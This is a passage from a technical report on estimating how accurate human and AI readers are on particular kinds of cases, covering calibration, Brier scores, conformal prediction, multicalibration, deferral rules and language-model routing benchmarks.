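where P is the probability of a correct verdict. Suppose examiners are right about clear prints 95% of the time and smudged prints 80% of the time. One examiner is right about clear prints 98% of the time and has never judged a smudged one. Without a combination term, the model adds her advantage on clear prints to the average for smudged ones, and predicts that she will be right on 91% of smudged prints.

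That figure depends on the assumption that an advantage on clear prints carries over to smudged ones. The combination term is meant to correct the figure when it doesn't, for example if she is unusually poor at smudged prints, but the model can't estimate that term until she has judged some. Morrison accepts that when examiners have no data under the relevant conditions, their figures would come entirely from their results under other conditions and from other examiners' results.

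Machine-learning researchers have developed similar models for annotators, the people who label images or text for training AI systems. Yan and colleagues proposed one in 2010 in which an annotator's accuracy depends on the features x of the case:

P(annotator t is correct on x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w_t · x + γ_t)))

The weights w_t measure how each feature affects this annotator's accuracy, and γ_t sets its general level. A radiologist with a large negative weight on breast density becomes less accurate as density increases, while another's accuracy may stay the same. Unlike the Rasch model, this one allows two readers to find different cases difficult. It also needs more data, because each reader has a separate weight for every feature.

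The model can be fitted without a reference standard. It estimates the correct answer together with the annotators' accuracy, giving more weight to those who seem reliable on that kind of case. This is useful when nobody can establish the truth, but if most annotators make the same mistake, the model will count it as correct. The EEG panels had the same problem.

In a model that Welinder and colleagues published the same year, each image has a position in a space with a few dimensions, and each annotator has their own way of dividing that space into "yes" and "no". The model can therefore distinguish an annotator who can't see a difference from one who sees it but sets a stricter standard. For Reviewers 2 and 4 in the EEG study, the model would use all 604 verdicts instead of the eight positive ones.

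For AI readers, Zhou and colleagues in 2025 rated how much tasks demand of each of several abilities, such as reasoning or specialist knowledge. They compared these ratings with a language model's results to build a profile of its abilities, and used the ratings to predict whether it would succeed on a new question. They reported better predictions than methods that used embeddings or a fine-tuned language model, especially on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks. This could help when a record contains no similar cases, since a legal question and a medical one may require similar reasoning. The method assumes that the rated demands include whatever causes the errors. Ratings of reasoning and knowledge alone won't predict a failure caused by an odd phrase in the question.

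All of these models can produce an estimate for any case, even one unlike anything in the record, so the analyst should still count the neighbours and say when there are none. Any neighbours that do exist can be used to check the estimate. If the model predicts that an examiner will be right on 91% of smudged prints, and she gets 12 of her first 20 right, the prediction was too high for her.

### Collecting more decisions

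Shrinkage, borrowing and modelling all matter less as the record grows, so it is worth planning to collect more verdicts. Morrison suggests giving examiners test items regularly and updating the estimate after each response. If a laboratory has 20 relevant verdicts from an examiner and hides two more test items in her work each week, it will have 73 in about six months. At that point, the priors of 0.915 and 0.5 in the earlier example would give results within five points of each other.

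Hospitals can also pool records more safely for an AI system than for radiologists, who are each a different reader. Copies of the same version with the same settings are the same reader, so ten hospitals can combine the system's verdicts into one record, provided they prepare their images in the same way and use comparable reference standards. If each hospital has seen only eight women with breast implants and cancer, the combined record covers 80.

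## Testing whether the local estimate predicts errors

A few hundred estimates of local accuracy can be checked against whether the reader's verdicts were correct, though a single verdict can't prove an estimate of 80% right or wrong. The test should show whether the reader makes fewer errors where the estimate is high, whether the estimated percentages are close to the reader's actual accuracy, and whether a simpler method would have predicted errors as well.

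### Designing the test

The analyst fixes every choice in the method, then calculates an estimate for each later case before anyone knows the correct answer. Once the answer is known, the analyst records whether the reader was right.

The local estimate should beat two baselines: the reader's overall accuracy, applied to every case, and the reader's calibrated confidence. For example, if a radiologist was right on 80% of the earlier verdicts she gave with 90% confidence, the calibrated figure for her next verdict at 90% confidence is 80%. Calculating this takes much less work than searching for neighbours. A local estimate that only equals calibrated confidence can still be useful if it adds information, so the analyst should also compare verdicts given with the same confidence and check whether the radiologist is right more often when the local estimate is higher.

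As in cross-validation, all of a patient's images should be on the same side of the split. Otherwise, near-duplicates could make the estimates look much more accurate than they would be for a new patient. The test cases should also come from a later period than the record, as they will in real use. If the clinic plans to use the estimates at another hospital, the analyst should also hold out a whole hospital.

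With the 39-month follow-up standard that Kelly and colleagues used for mammograms, a clinic could not fully score its January 2026 verdicts until April 2029. Scoring only the verdicts on women who had biopsies would be quicker but would bring back the bias described earlier. A clinic that has kept old images and verdicts can avoid the wait by building the record from older years and testing on more recent years for which follow-up is complete.

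### The Brier score

The squared difference used earlier to choose the number of neighbours is also the usual score for this test. Averaged over all cases, it is called the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950:

Brier score = average of (c_i − â_i)²

As before, c_i is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an error, and â_i is the estimate. Lower scores are better. If the true accuracy on a kind of case is a, the expected score for an estimate â is

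a(1 − a) + (â − a)²

No method can reduce the first part, which comes from the unpredictability of single verdicts. The second part is zero only when the estimate equals the true accuracy, so an analyst can't improve the expected score by exaggerating. Statisticians call a measure with this property proper. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025) assessed whether 32 measures were proper and whether they mixed statistical performance with the consequences of errors. Only 17 were satisfactory on both counts, and the popular F1 score failed on both.

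The table applies the formula to the reader who is right on 95% of 900 typical cases and 60% of 100 atypical ones. It assumes all the neighbours are the same kind of case as the new one. The shrunk estimate uses a prior worth ten cases, as in the previous section.

| Estimate | All cases | Typical | Atypical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.915 for every case | 0.078 | 0.049 | 0.339 |
| Share correct among 5 neighbours | 0.080 | 0.057 | 0.288 |
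| Share correct among 20 neighbours | 0.070 | 0.050 | 0.252 |
| 20 neighbours, shrunk towards 0.915 | 0.069 | 0.049 | 0.256 |
| 0.95 or 0.60, by kind | 0.067 | 0.048 | 0.240 |

About 90% of the possible improvement on the first row comes from the atypical cases. Choosing a method by its average result can lead to the wrong choice, because using five neighbours does worse on average than using overall accuracy but better on atypical cases.

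An average score can hide a complete failure on atypical cases. Suppose a program gives 0.95 for typical cases but falls back on 0.915 for atypical ones because it finds no neighbours. Its average score is 0.077, slightly better than the baseline, yet it overstates accuracy on every atypical case by 31.5 percentage points. The analyst should define atypical cases before the test and report their results separately. The report should also give the share of cases for which the method produced no estimate, and compare methods only on cases where they all produced one.

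Small tests will often miss a real improvement. For this reader, the expected gain from knowing both accuracies is about twice its standard error in a test on 340 cases, so the result would reach statistical significance only about half the time. About 700 cases would raise that to 80%. The 340-case test would also include only about 34 atypical cases, so it would measure the reader's accuracy on them only to within about 16 points.

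### Calibration plots and error curves

A calibration plot shows whether the estimates are right. The analyst groups the test cases by their estimates and plots each group's average estimate against the share of verdicts that were correct. Points on the diagonal mean good calibration, and points below it mean the estimates were too high. For a group of 200 cases with an average estimate of 90%, chance will often move the point by two percentage points, so the plot should include an interval around each point.

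Giving every case the reader's overall accuracy, 0.915, would put a single point exactly on the diagonal, so the estimates also have to separate correct verdicts from errors. To measure this, the analyst can accept verdicts in order from the highest estimate to the lowest and plot the error rate among accepted cases against the share accepted. For the same reader, the error rate is 5% when the top 90% of cases are accepted, 6.8% at 95%, and 8.5% when all are accepted. With overall accuracy as the only guide, the order is random and the expected error rate is 8.5% throughout.

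The curve depends only on the order of the estimates, as do the AUCs that Habas and colleagues reported, so the analyst needs both plots. *Evaluation of performance measures* recommends a similar combination for medical models that predict a yes-or-no outcome: the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for each outcome. In this test, the yes-or-no outcome is whether the reader was right.

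### A benchmark of five methods

Correia and colleagues compared five ways of scoring the reliability of single predictions. Using laboratory results from a private hospital in Indonesia, they trained a logistic regression model on 3,970 records to predict whether a patient would be admitted. The features were age, sex and six blood measurements. On the other 442 records, the model was right 73.0% of the time and had an AUC of 0.76. They repeated the whole process ten times with different random splits.

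Each method gave every prediction a score from 0 to 1:

- **Subtractive clustering** and **DBSCAN** look for dense clusters of training cases. The score depends on the size of the cluster that the new case falls into, and is zero outside any cluster.
- **The distance method** counts nearby training cases whose correct label matches the prediction. Nine or more give a score of 1.
- **The interpretable confidence measure (ICM)** compares the nearest neighbours whose labels match the prediction with those whose labels don't, and gives closer neighbours more weight.
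- **The combined method** multiplies three numbers: how many neighbours there are (up to nine, divided by nine), the share whose labels match the prediction, and the share for which the model made the same prediction.

The table combines the published averages for both predictions, so the figures are approximate. About 29% of all predictions were wrong.

| Method | Share of cases scoring 0.1 or less | Error rate among them | Share of cases scoring above 0.9 | Error rate among them |
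|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtractive clustering | 92% | 29% | 6% | 23% |
| DBSCAN | 69% | 29% | 15% | 26% |
| Distance | 20% | 39% | 30% | 20% |
| ICM | 60% | 37% | 0% | none |
| Combined | 24% | 43% | 6% | 8% |

Clustering did poorly. It gave most predictions a score near zero, and those predictions were wrong about as often as predictions overall. Correia and colleagues concluded that the combined method, which uses both density and local fit, was the best of the five. The error rate fell fairly steadily as its score rose, and its scores covered the whole range.

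Their case against ICM is weaker. They called it overly restrictive because it rarely gave a score above 0.5, but the scale of the scores doesn't affect how they rank the predictions. In the published averages, the 18% of predictions with the highest ICM scores had an error rate of about 11%, compared with about 13% for the 16% with the highest combined scores. ICM also had a slightly lower error rate when each method accepted about 40% of cases. These differences are small enough to be chance, but the combined method has no clear advantage on the curve of error against share accepted.

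Some score ranges contained very few predictions. The combined method made no errors on admissions with scores above 0.8, but there were only about two such predictions in each split, or 23 across all ten. With so few, the true error rate could still be over 10%.

The combined score is also not a probability of being correct, although Correia and colleagues define reliability that way. If a new case has three neighbours and all agree with the prediction, the score is 3/9, or 0.33. Predictions with scores of 0.1 or less were right about 57% of the time. Treated as a probability, the score would have a Brier score of roughly 0.33, much worse than the 0.21 from giving every case the model's overall accuracy. Replacing each score with the accuracy observed in its range would lower the Brier score to about 0.195, modestly better than 0.21. The share of neighbours whose labels match the prediction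 already estimates local accuracy, and it would have been worth testing by itself.

The benchmark's strengths are that it tested all five methods on the same model and data, and that its code is public. But it used one data set with random splits, so it can't show how well the methods would work at another hospital or in a later year. The neighbours also came from the model's own training data, which probably didn't distort the results much because a model with so few parameters can't memorize thousands of records.

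### Why exact guarantees for every case are impossible

A test shows how well the estimates worked on average or for particular groups. A guarantee for the patient at hand would be better, but mathematicians have shown that no useful method can provide one without assumptions.

The main results concern conformal prediction, which uses the same ranking idea as the outlier p-values described earlier. It gives a set of answers that should include the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Suppose an AI system estimates a child's bone age as 10 years, and 95% of its past errors were smaller than 1.5 years. The set is then roughly 8.5 to 11.5 years. If past and new cases are exchangeable, a small correction for sample size makes the 95% guarantee exact, however inaccurate the AI system is.

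That guarantee is an average over patients. Barber, Candès and colleagues point out in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) that a doctor's 95% ranges could meet it and still be wrong for every patient under 25, if they were right often enough for older ones. They also restate a result from Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) that when features are continuous, any method that guarantees 95% for every individual case, whatever the data are like, must give ranges with infinite average width at almost every case. This is because no two patients match exactly, so without assumptions, past patients provide no information about outcomes for someone with exactly this patient's features.

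Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker goal, a 95% guarantee for every possible group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A method can achieve this by aiming for 99.5% overall, because if more than 5% of the ranges were wrong in a group that large, more than 0.5% would be wrong overall. But this makes the ranges very wide, and they proved that no method can do substantially better.

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studied a question closer to local accuracy: how to give a confidence interval for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the reader is right. Suppose the reader is right 90% of the time on every kind of case. With 1,000 past verdicts, an ordinary interval for overall accuracy would be about 4 percentage points wide. By Barber's formula, a 95% interval for local accuracy that requires no assumptions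 must be at least 75 points wide on average, even with a billion past verdicts.

Two different readers can produce the same record. One has a 90% chance of being right on every case. The other is certain to be right on 90% of cases and certain to be wrong on the rest, with the two kinds scattered at random. If no case ever repeats, we can't tell these readers apart, however much data we collect. An interval built without assumptions has to allow for both, so it usually has to extend to 0% or 100%.

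Local estimates can still be useful, but they depend on an assumption, usually the smoothness described earlier. The impossibility doesn't apply when features have only a few values. If the analyst uses just the four categories of breast density, each category will have many past cases, and an ordinary confidence interval for each one is valid.

### Localised conformal prediction

Localised conformal prediction gives more weight to past errors on similar cases. If the AI system's errors on children like this one are often as large as 2.5 years, the range widens to run from 7.5 to 12.5 years. *Localized Conformal Prediction* (2021) introduced a version that guarantees, without assumptions, that ranges will contain the true value 95% of the time on average across all cases. Its guarantee for cases similar to the one at hand holds only under certain assumptions.

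Simply weighting the past errors by similarity isn't enough. As Hore and Barber (2023), in *Conformal prediction with local weights*, explain, this can make even the average coverage much too high or too low. They propose a randomized method:

1. Pick a random point near the new case.
2. Weight the past cases by how close they are to that point, not to the new case.
3. Give the new case a weight in the same way, and treat its unknown error as infinitely large.
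4. Use the weighted 95th percentile of the errors to set the range.

This restores the average guarantee and adds an approximate one for groups of similar cases. Suppose that the group is everyone within a distance r of some patient, that the random point is never more than h from the new case, and that cases are spread evenly. With d features, coverage in the group is at least

95% − [1 − (1 − 2h/r)^d]

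If h is 1% of r, the guarantee is 93% with one feature, 85% with five and 77% with ten. Actual coverage may be higher. A smaller h strengthens the guarantee but gives weight to fewer past cases, and if there are too few, the range becomes infinite. Because of the random point, running the method twice on the same patient can give different ranges.

*Beyond Marginal Validity* (Conrad, Isaev and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on the gap between this method's coverage for individual cases and the correct coverage, assuming that errors change gradually and no region is too sparse. The limit involves the same trade-off as choosing a bandwidth for local accuracy. With the best bandwidth h and a basic smoothness assumption, halving the limit takes about 8 times as many cases with one feature, 128 times as many with five, and 4,096 times as many with ten. Like the formulas for the best number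 of neighbours, the limit includes unknown constants, so a clinic can't use it to calculate a number to quote.

All of these guarantees are about a set of answers, not about whether a reader's verdict is right. For a yes-or-no question, the set may contain "cancer", "no cancer" or both. In hard cases it will often contain both, so it includes the right answer but doesn't help anyone decide whether to believe the radiologist.

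### Multicalibration

Multicalibration applies more directly to local accuracy. It requires estimates to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list, even if the groups overlap. For example, when the estimate is 80%, the reader should be right about 80% of the time among women with dense breasts, and also among women under 50. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) credits the idea to Hébert-Johnson and colleagues (2018) and notes that correcting each group separately fails when groups overlap.

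The table shows why, using an invented reader and 100 women in each row.

| Women | True accuracy | Corrected by density only | Corrected by age only | Corrected repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither dense nor under 50 | 95% | 90% | 90% | 97.5% |
| Dense only | 85% | 75% | 90% | 82.5% |
| Under 50 only | 85% | 90% | 75% | 82.5% |
| Both | 65% | 75% | 75% | 67.5% |

The two separate corrections give different estimates for women with only one of the features, and both are 10 points too high for women with both. Multicalibration algorithms find the group with the largest error, correct its estimates and repeat. In the last column, every estimate starts at the overall accuracy of 82.5%. The program lowers the estimates by 7.5 points for women with dense breasts and raises them by 7.5 for the others, then does the same by age. This brings every estimate within 2.5 points of the true accuracy,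 although nobody listed "dense and under 50" as a group. The full method also checks each range of estimates within a group, and could remove the remaining errors.

The guarantee covers groups, not individuals, and *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) points out that it applies only to groups that someone specified in advance or that the search flagged. If surgical scars cause a reader's errors but scarring isn't among the features, the estimates can be multicalibrated and still be far too high for women with scars. Very small groups are also a problem. Researchers often check a fixed list of groups and can set a minimum size, as in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026).

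Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) argue in *MCGrad* that companies have made little use of multicalibration partly because staff struggle to specify the groups. Their algorithm, developed at Meta, is meant to work without specified groups and on very large data sets. A clinic with a few thousand verdicts has a different problem, because each group must contain enough errors to measure. It can probably check only a few groups reliably, such as those defined by density and age, which are known to affect the reader.

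### Calibrating on recent local scans

In *Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment*, Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues tested a group guarantee at Massachusetts General Hospital, using an existing AI system that looked for bleeding and other serious abnormalities on head CT scans. Their method sorts scans into high-risk, low-risk and uncertain groups. It sets the cut-offs using recent scans from the same hospital, so that the high-risk group has a high positive predictive value and the low-risk group a high negative predictive value.

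The main data set contained 9,122 consecutive exams, with answers taken from radiology reports and checked by a senior neuroradiologist. The researchers used 3,000 exams to fit the method and tested it on the rest. With targets of 90% for positive predictions and 95% for negative ones, the method classed 14% of scans as uncertain. It produced 8 false positives, compared with 233 for a single cut-off with the same negative predictive value.

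False positives fell from 233 to 8, or from 45% of the positive results to 5%, which implies that true positives also fell, from about 285 to about 150. The other abnormal scans must have moved to the uncertain or low-risk groups, so the method is useful only if someone reads the uncertain scans promptly.

The researchers also tested the method on 827 exams that an experienced neuroradiologist had carefully labelled. The positive predictive value met its target, but the negative predictive value did not. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the reference standard, because fewer abnormalities were missing from these labels than from the ones used for calibration. The guarantee therefore holds only if the calibration scans and their labels represent future cases. It also covers each risk group as a whole, so a patient with an unusual scan could face a much higher chance of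 error than her group's average.

### Signs of failure

Problems can also appear after a method has passed its test. The table lists four common signs.

| Sign | Likely causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Almost every estimate is close to overall accuracy | Too many neighbours, too much shrinkage, or features unrelated to the reader's errors. The reader may also be equally accurate on all cases. | Try fewer neighbours and a weaker prior on the older data, and test whether accuracy differs between kinds of case |
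| Estimates are too high where similar cases are scarce | Shrinkage towards overall accuracy, or a maximum distance that lets in unlike cases | Make a separate calibration plot for cases with a small effective sample size |
| The estimate changes sharply with the number of neighbours | Chance, several images from one patient, or a boundary between easy and hard cases | Look at the neighbours that caused the change |
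| Estimates get worse after a certain date | A model update, a new threshold, a new scanner, or different patients | Compare expected and actual errors each month |

The estimate normally changes somewhat with the number of neighbours. If a reader is right on 80% of similar cases, going from 10 neighbours to 20 will typically move the estimate by about 9 points through chance alone. A change of 25 points more likely means that the added cases are of a different kind.

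Monthly monitoring needs only the estimates and the outcomes. If a clinic accepts 200 verdicts with an average estimated accuracy of 95%, it should expect about 10 errors, give or take 3. Seventeen errors in one month would be a reason to investigate, and a second such month would be strong evidence that the estimates are too high. After a model update, the clinic should immediately rebuild the record from stored images rather than wait for errors to accumulate.

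Many hospitals don't monitor AI systems this closely. In a Stanford University policy brief, Cheuy, Na and colleagues report that radiology accounts for about 76% of the AI-enabled medical devices the US Food and Drug Administration has authorized. Many radiology tools get little monitoring once in use, so clinicians have to judge for themselves which results to trust.

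## Choosing between readers and asking for another opinion

A clinic with local estimates for several readers can use them to decide who should judge a case and whether one verdict is enough. A workable rule has four steps:

1. Find similar past cases that all the readers have judged, and drop any reader whose record doesn't represent the new case.
2. Calculate each reader's local error rates on those shared neighbours.
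3. Multiply each type of error by its cost, then add the cost of the reading and of any delay.
4. Choose the reader with the lowest total, provided that reader reaches a minimum local accuracy fixed in advance. If nobody does, or if no reader is left after step 1, defer, which means passing the case to someone else or ordering another test.

All readers have to be compared on the same neighbours. If a radiologist was right on 90% of her own neighbours and an AI system on 80% of its own, the gap might exist only because her clinic takes clearer images. The simplest way to get shared neighbours is to start with cases the person has already judged and run the AI system on the stored images.

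A less accurate reader can be the better choice if its errors do less harm. In the British screening data from the first section, the AI system raised about five extra false alarms for each extra cancer it caught, so it is the better reader if missing a cancer is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm. This threshold can differ for a particular kind of patient. If the AI system caught only two more cancers and raised 30 more false alarms among 1,000 women like the patient, a miss would have to be more than 15 times as bad.

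The same arithmetic applies to second opinions. Suppose a second reader would correct 12 errors in every 100 similar cases and introduce 4 new ones. The clinic then avoids one error for every 12.5 opinions, so it should ask only if avoiding that error outweighs the burden of 12.5 opinions, including the harm done by waiting. For a suspected prolonged seizure, that harm may outweigh the benefit of another opinion. Deferring to another reader also helps only if that reader is likely to do better, so the clinic should check their accuracy on similar cases too.

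### When the better reader is uncertain

Suppose a radiologist and an AI system have both judged the 20 past cases most similar to a new one.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human right | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Human wrong | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 11 | 9 | 20 |

The human scores 70% and the AI system 55%. Both were right or both were wrong on 11 cases, which can't show which reader is better. On the other nine, the human was right six times and the AI system three times. If the two readers were equally accurate, each of those nine cases would be as likely to favour one as the other, and the chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be 260/512, or about 0.51. This calculation is the exact version of McNemar's test. A 95% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from about 14 points in the AI system's favour to 44 points in the human's.

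A p-value of 0.51 doesn't show that the readers are equally good. With 100 neighbours in the same proportions, the split would be 30 to 15 and the p-value about 0.04.

If someone has to choose now and all errors are equally serious, the human is still the better choice. Assuming that every possible split was equally likely beforehand, there is about an 83% chance that she is the more accurate reader on such cases. But suppose that in the wider record, the AI system was right in 60% of the cases that only one of them got right. Counting that record as ten more cases, four of which the human got right, lowers her expected share from 6/9 to (6 + 4) / (9 + 10), or 53%, which is close to even.

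The clinic can often avoid choosing by having both readers assess the case. For a yes-or-no question, they would have agreed on 11 of the 20 neighbours and been right on 8 of those, or 73%. That is barely better than the human's 70%, because agreement with a reader who is right 55% of the time adds little evidence. Sending the nine disagreements to a third reader would raise overall accuracy to 85% at most, since nobody would review the three cases both got wrong.

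Once both readers have given verdicts, the analyst should use only the neighbours that received the same pair of verdicts. If the human's verdict is "cancer" and the AI system's is "no cancer", cases where the verdicts were reversed may be misleading. With 20 neighbours, this might leave only four or five cases, so a third opinion is usually sensible when an error would be serious.

### Why readers fail together

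It is tempting to treat two readers' errors as independent. If each is right on 80% of similar cases and they agree, the probability that they are right would then be

0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 94%

But the result depends on how often both are wrong, which can't be worked out from their separate accuracies. The table shows the possibilities for a yes-or-no question.

| Both wrong | Both right | Accuracy when they agree |
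|---|---|---|
| 4% (independent errors) | 64% | 94% |
| 8% | 68% | 89% |
| 12% | 72% | 86% |
| 20% (always wrong together) | 80% | 80% |

In the last row, the second reader adds nothing.

Readers can make the same mistake because the image is blurred, the tumour is faint, or the decisive information isn't in the file. Two AI systems may have learned from the same mislabelled images. A person who has seen an AI system's output may repeat its mistake. In the PERFORMS test sets, people tended to miss the tumours that Lunit's system failed to locate.

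Some of this dependence disappears when the neighbours are well chosen. Suppose two readers are each right on 95% of easy cases and 55% of hard ones, with independent errors within each kind. In an even mixture, both will be wrong on about 10% of cases, but multiplying their average error rates gives only 6%. Someone who can separate easy cases from hard ones can get the correct figure by multiplying the error rates within each kind. No similarity measure separates them perfectly, so it is better to count how often both readers were right and how often both were wrong on the shared neighbours.

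### A study of hoarse voices

*Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually detailed data on shared errors. Thirty-two ear, nose and throat clinicians in China listened to recordings of patients' voices, read background information, and chose one of seven categories, such as a benign growth, a possible cancer or a healthy voice. The reference standard was a specialist's assessment, including a camera examination of the larynx, with tissue tests for precancerous and cancerous lesions. Each clinician judged 25 patients, making 800 assessments in all.

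One to two weeks later, the clinicians judged the same patients again, this time seeing their own earlier answers and a card showing an AI model's suggested category and reasons. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Assessments | Clinician right alone | Clinician right after seeing the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 536 | 296 (55.2%) | 375 (70.0%) |
| Model wrong | 264 | 102 (38.6%) | 79 (29.9%) |
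| All | 800 | 398 (49.8%) | 454 (56.8%) |

The clinicians were less accurate on the cases the model got wrong, even before they saw any AI output. The clinician and the model were both wrong in 162 assessments, whereas independent errors would have produced about 133. The size of the gap is uncertain because the model was wrong about only 55 patients, and several clinicians judged each patient.

The consequences are larger when the two agree. The clinician's first answer matched the model's in 371 assessments, and 296 of those shared answers (80%) were right. If errors were independent and wrong answers fell evenly across the other six categories, about 92% would be right. Matching mistakes are more likely than that because some categories are more common than others, but a clinic that multiplied the two accuracies would still expect far fewer errors than it got.

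Seeing the card helped clinicians on average but hurt when the model was wrong. In 24 of the 102 assessments where the clinician was right at first and the model was wrong, the clinician switched to the model's answer. When clinicians initially disagreed with the model, they adopted its answer 39% of the time if it was right and 30% if it was wrong, but that difference could be due to chance after correction for multiple comparisons. The gain came mostly from the model being right more often than the clinicians, rather than from clinicians knowing when to follow it.

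Better selection could have raised accuracy well above the clinicians' 57%. The model alone was right in 67% of these assessments, and at least one of the two was right in 80%.

The card did show the share of the model's repeated runs on a patient's recordings that gave the same answer, which they could have used as a guide. The card's benefit didn't vary appreciably with that share. Hou and colleagues point out that it measures stability, not the probability of being right, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

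Overall accuracy understates the benefit of catching more precancerous and cancerous lesions. Sensitivity for these lesions rose from 53.9% to 75.0%, while specificity fell from 90.6% to 88.1%. That means 27 more lesions were caught, with about 17 more false alarms, a trade-off most patients would accept.

The study took place at one voice centre. It also had no group that reconsidered its answers without the card, so second thoughts may explain part of the change. They probably don't explain all of it, because clinicians changed only 5% of their correct answers when the model agreed with them, compared with the 24% who switched to a wrong model answer. A second opinion is therefore more likely to be independent if the reader gives it before seeing the first verdict.

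### Learning to defer

A program can also make the choice between readers. Woods and colleagues' local-accuracy method did this for classifiers in the 1990s. In 2018 Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed "learning to defer", in which an AI system learns to answer a question or pass it to a person. During training, the system incurs a penalty for each wrong answer it gives. If it defers, the penalty is

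(1 if the person was wrong, 0 if right) + the cost of asking

The system learns to keep cases the person tends to get wrong, even if it isn't very accurate on them either, and to hand over cases the person handles well. It needs many of that person's past verdicts, and it may have to be retrained for a new colleague with different weaknesses. If the clinic instead looks up how readers did on similar past cases, it only has to add the new colleague's record.

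CoDoC, which Google researchers published in 2023, adds a rule to an existing AI system for when to accept its verdict and when to defer to a clinician. The system doesn't need retraining. The rule is based on past cases, which show the ranges of the system's confidence score where it did better than clinicians and the ranges where it did worse. The developers reported 25% fewer false positives on a British mammography data set, with no additional missed cancers. CoDoC in effect treats cases with similar scores as neighbours, so it can't separate two kinds of case that receive the same score.

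### Choosing among language models

The largest current tests of selection by neighbours involve language models, which differ in price and in what they do well. Researchers call the choice of a model for each question "routing". In the basic nearest-neighbour method, as *VDAR-Router* (2026) describes it, a program uses embeddings to find the most similar past questions and combines each model's results on them. It then picks the model with the highest value of

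average score on the neighbours − λ × cost

where λ states how much quality the user would give up to save money. This is the decision rule above with language models as readers. Getting shared neighbours is easy because every model can answer every past question.

In *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, Li (2025) compared this method with more elaborate ones that learn to predict each model's score. Li rated each method out of 100 for the quality it achieved across a range of budgets. The table gives averages over ten sets of text benchmarks.

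| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Perfect choice, made in hindsight | 64.91 |
| Linear model | 53.14 |
| 100 nearest neighbours | 52.68 |
| Graph neural network | 51.82 |
| Simple neural network | 51.71 |
| Attention-based network | 50.18 |
| 10 nearest neighbours | 49.23 |
| Random choice | 40.35 |

Looking up 100 neighbours beat most of the learned methods, though not the linear model, and took less than a tenth of the graph network's time. Ten neighbours were too few, scoring 39.67 on one benchmark, where random choice scored 41.98 and 100 neighbours scored 56.18.

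Li also tested the methods on kinds of question missing from their training data. The 100-neighbour method lost the fewest points, 2.6, but the linear model started slightly higher and finished with almost the same score, 73.7 against the 100-neighbour method's 73.9. For single questions, Li recommends checking the distance to the farthest of the k neighbours and switching to another strategy when that distance is unusually large. This is similar to checking whether a record represents a case.

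Li's reference points were random choice and perfect choice. A more demanding baseline than random choice is to use the best single model for every question. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included this baseline in tests with 33 models and 21 data sets. The leading routers performed about equally well, and several methods, including a commercial router, did not reliably beat the best single model. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the benchmark's averages for the tests that ignored cost. Random choice scored 48.8, the best single model 68.0, the best router 71.9, and perfect choice 91.6. Picking the best model for each data set in hindsight scored 73.1, so the best router did little more than recognize whether a question was about, say, mathematics or programming.

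Part of the gap between real routers and a perfect choice is due to luck. Suppose 20 models each have a 5% chance of guessing the answer to a question. At least one will be right 64% of the time, so a perfect choice in hindsight scores 64%, although no real router could do better than 5%. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) corrects earlier estimates for this kind of bias, known as the optimizer's curse. In at least one benchmark, however, luck explains little of the gap. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine models answer each question ten times and took the majority result, and about 93% of the gap remained.

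Lu and colleagues compared 21 routers on five benchmarks. The nearest-neighbour method averaged 76.95% accuracy and the best router 77.01%. Even the best configurations were 10.6 to 29.4 points below what perfect choice of model would achieve. The routers mostly learned which models were strongest overall and kept choosing them, including on hard questions that only a few models could answer. Those questions made up 9% to 43% of each benchmark but accounted for more than half the gap. In *LLMRouterBench*, two leading routers were right on only about 24% of the questions that at most three of 20 models could answer.

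More data helped only slightly. Lu and colleagues increased the training set from about 23,000 questions to 302,000, used a larger network to represent the questions, and fine-tuned that network for eight routers. The routers' accuracy rose by an average of 1.24 points, to 69.4%. Nearest neighbours matched that average with the larger data set and network but no fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues suggest that a router may need to see part of a model's attempt, because the question alone doesn't show where a particular model will go wrong.

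In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the record contains no questions from the same family as the new one, such as school mathematics or common-sense reasoning. They subtracted a penalty for cost from the scores and averaged the results over 13 penalty sizes.

| Method | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.662 | 0.758 |
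| 100 neighbours, ordinary embeddings | 0.662 | 0.753 |
| 100 neighbours, internal states of a language model | 0.701 | 0.773 |

With ordinary embeddings, looking up neighbours was no better than always using one model. The search still returned 100 questions, but usually about 80% came from a single family with a similar topic or format, and that family was rarely the best guide to which model to choose. This result is compatible with Li's finding that nearest neighbours lose the least on unfamiliar questions, because a method can lose less than other methods and still be no better than always using one model.

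The improvement in the last row came from changing the similarity measure. Torti and colleagues ran each question partway through a language model and compared the internal states. The new measure more often retrieved questions with the same answer format, such as multiple choice, though that doesn't fully explain the gain. They chose which layer to use after exploring RouterBench, so the gain reported there may be slightly overstated, but results on SPROUT also improved.

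A new similarity measure doesn't always help. *When Offline Selectors Cannot Beat the Best Single Model* (2026) used the ten most similar students to choose among models that predict who will drop out of online courses. Four ways of comparing students all gave an accuracy between 74% and 76%. Before using any automatic selector, a clinic should therefore check on later cases that it is more accurate than the best single reader.

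### Showing the estimates to people

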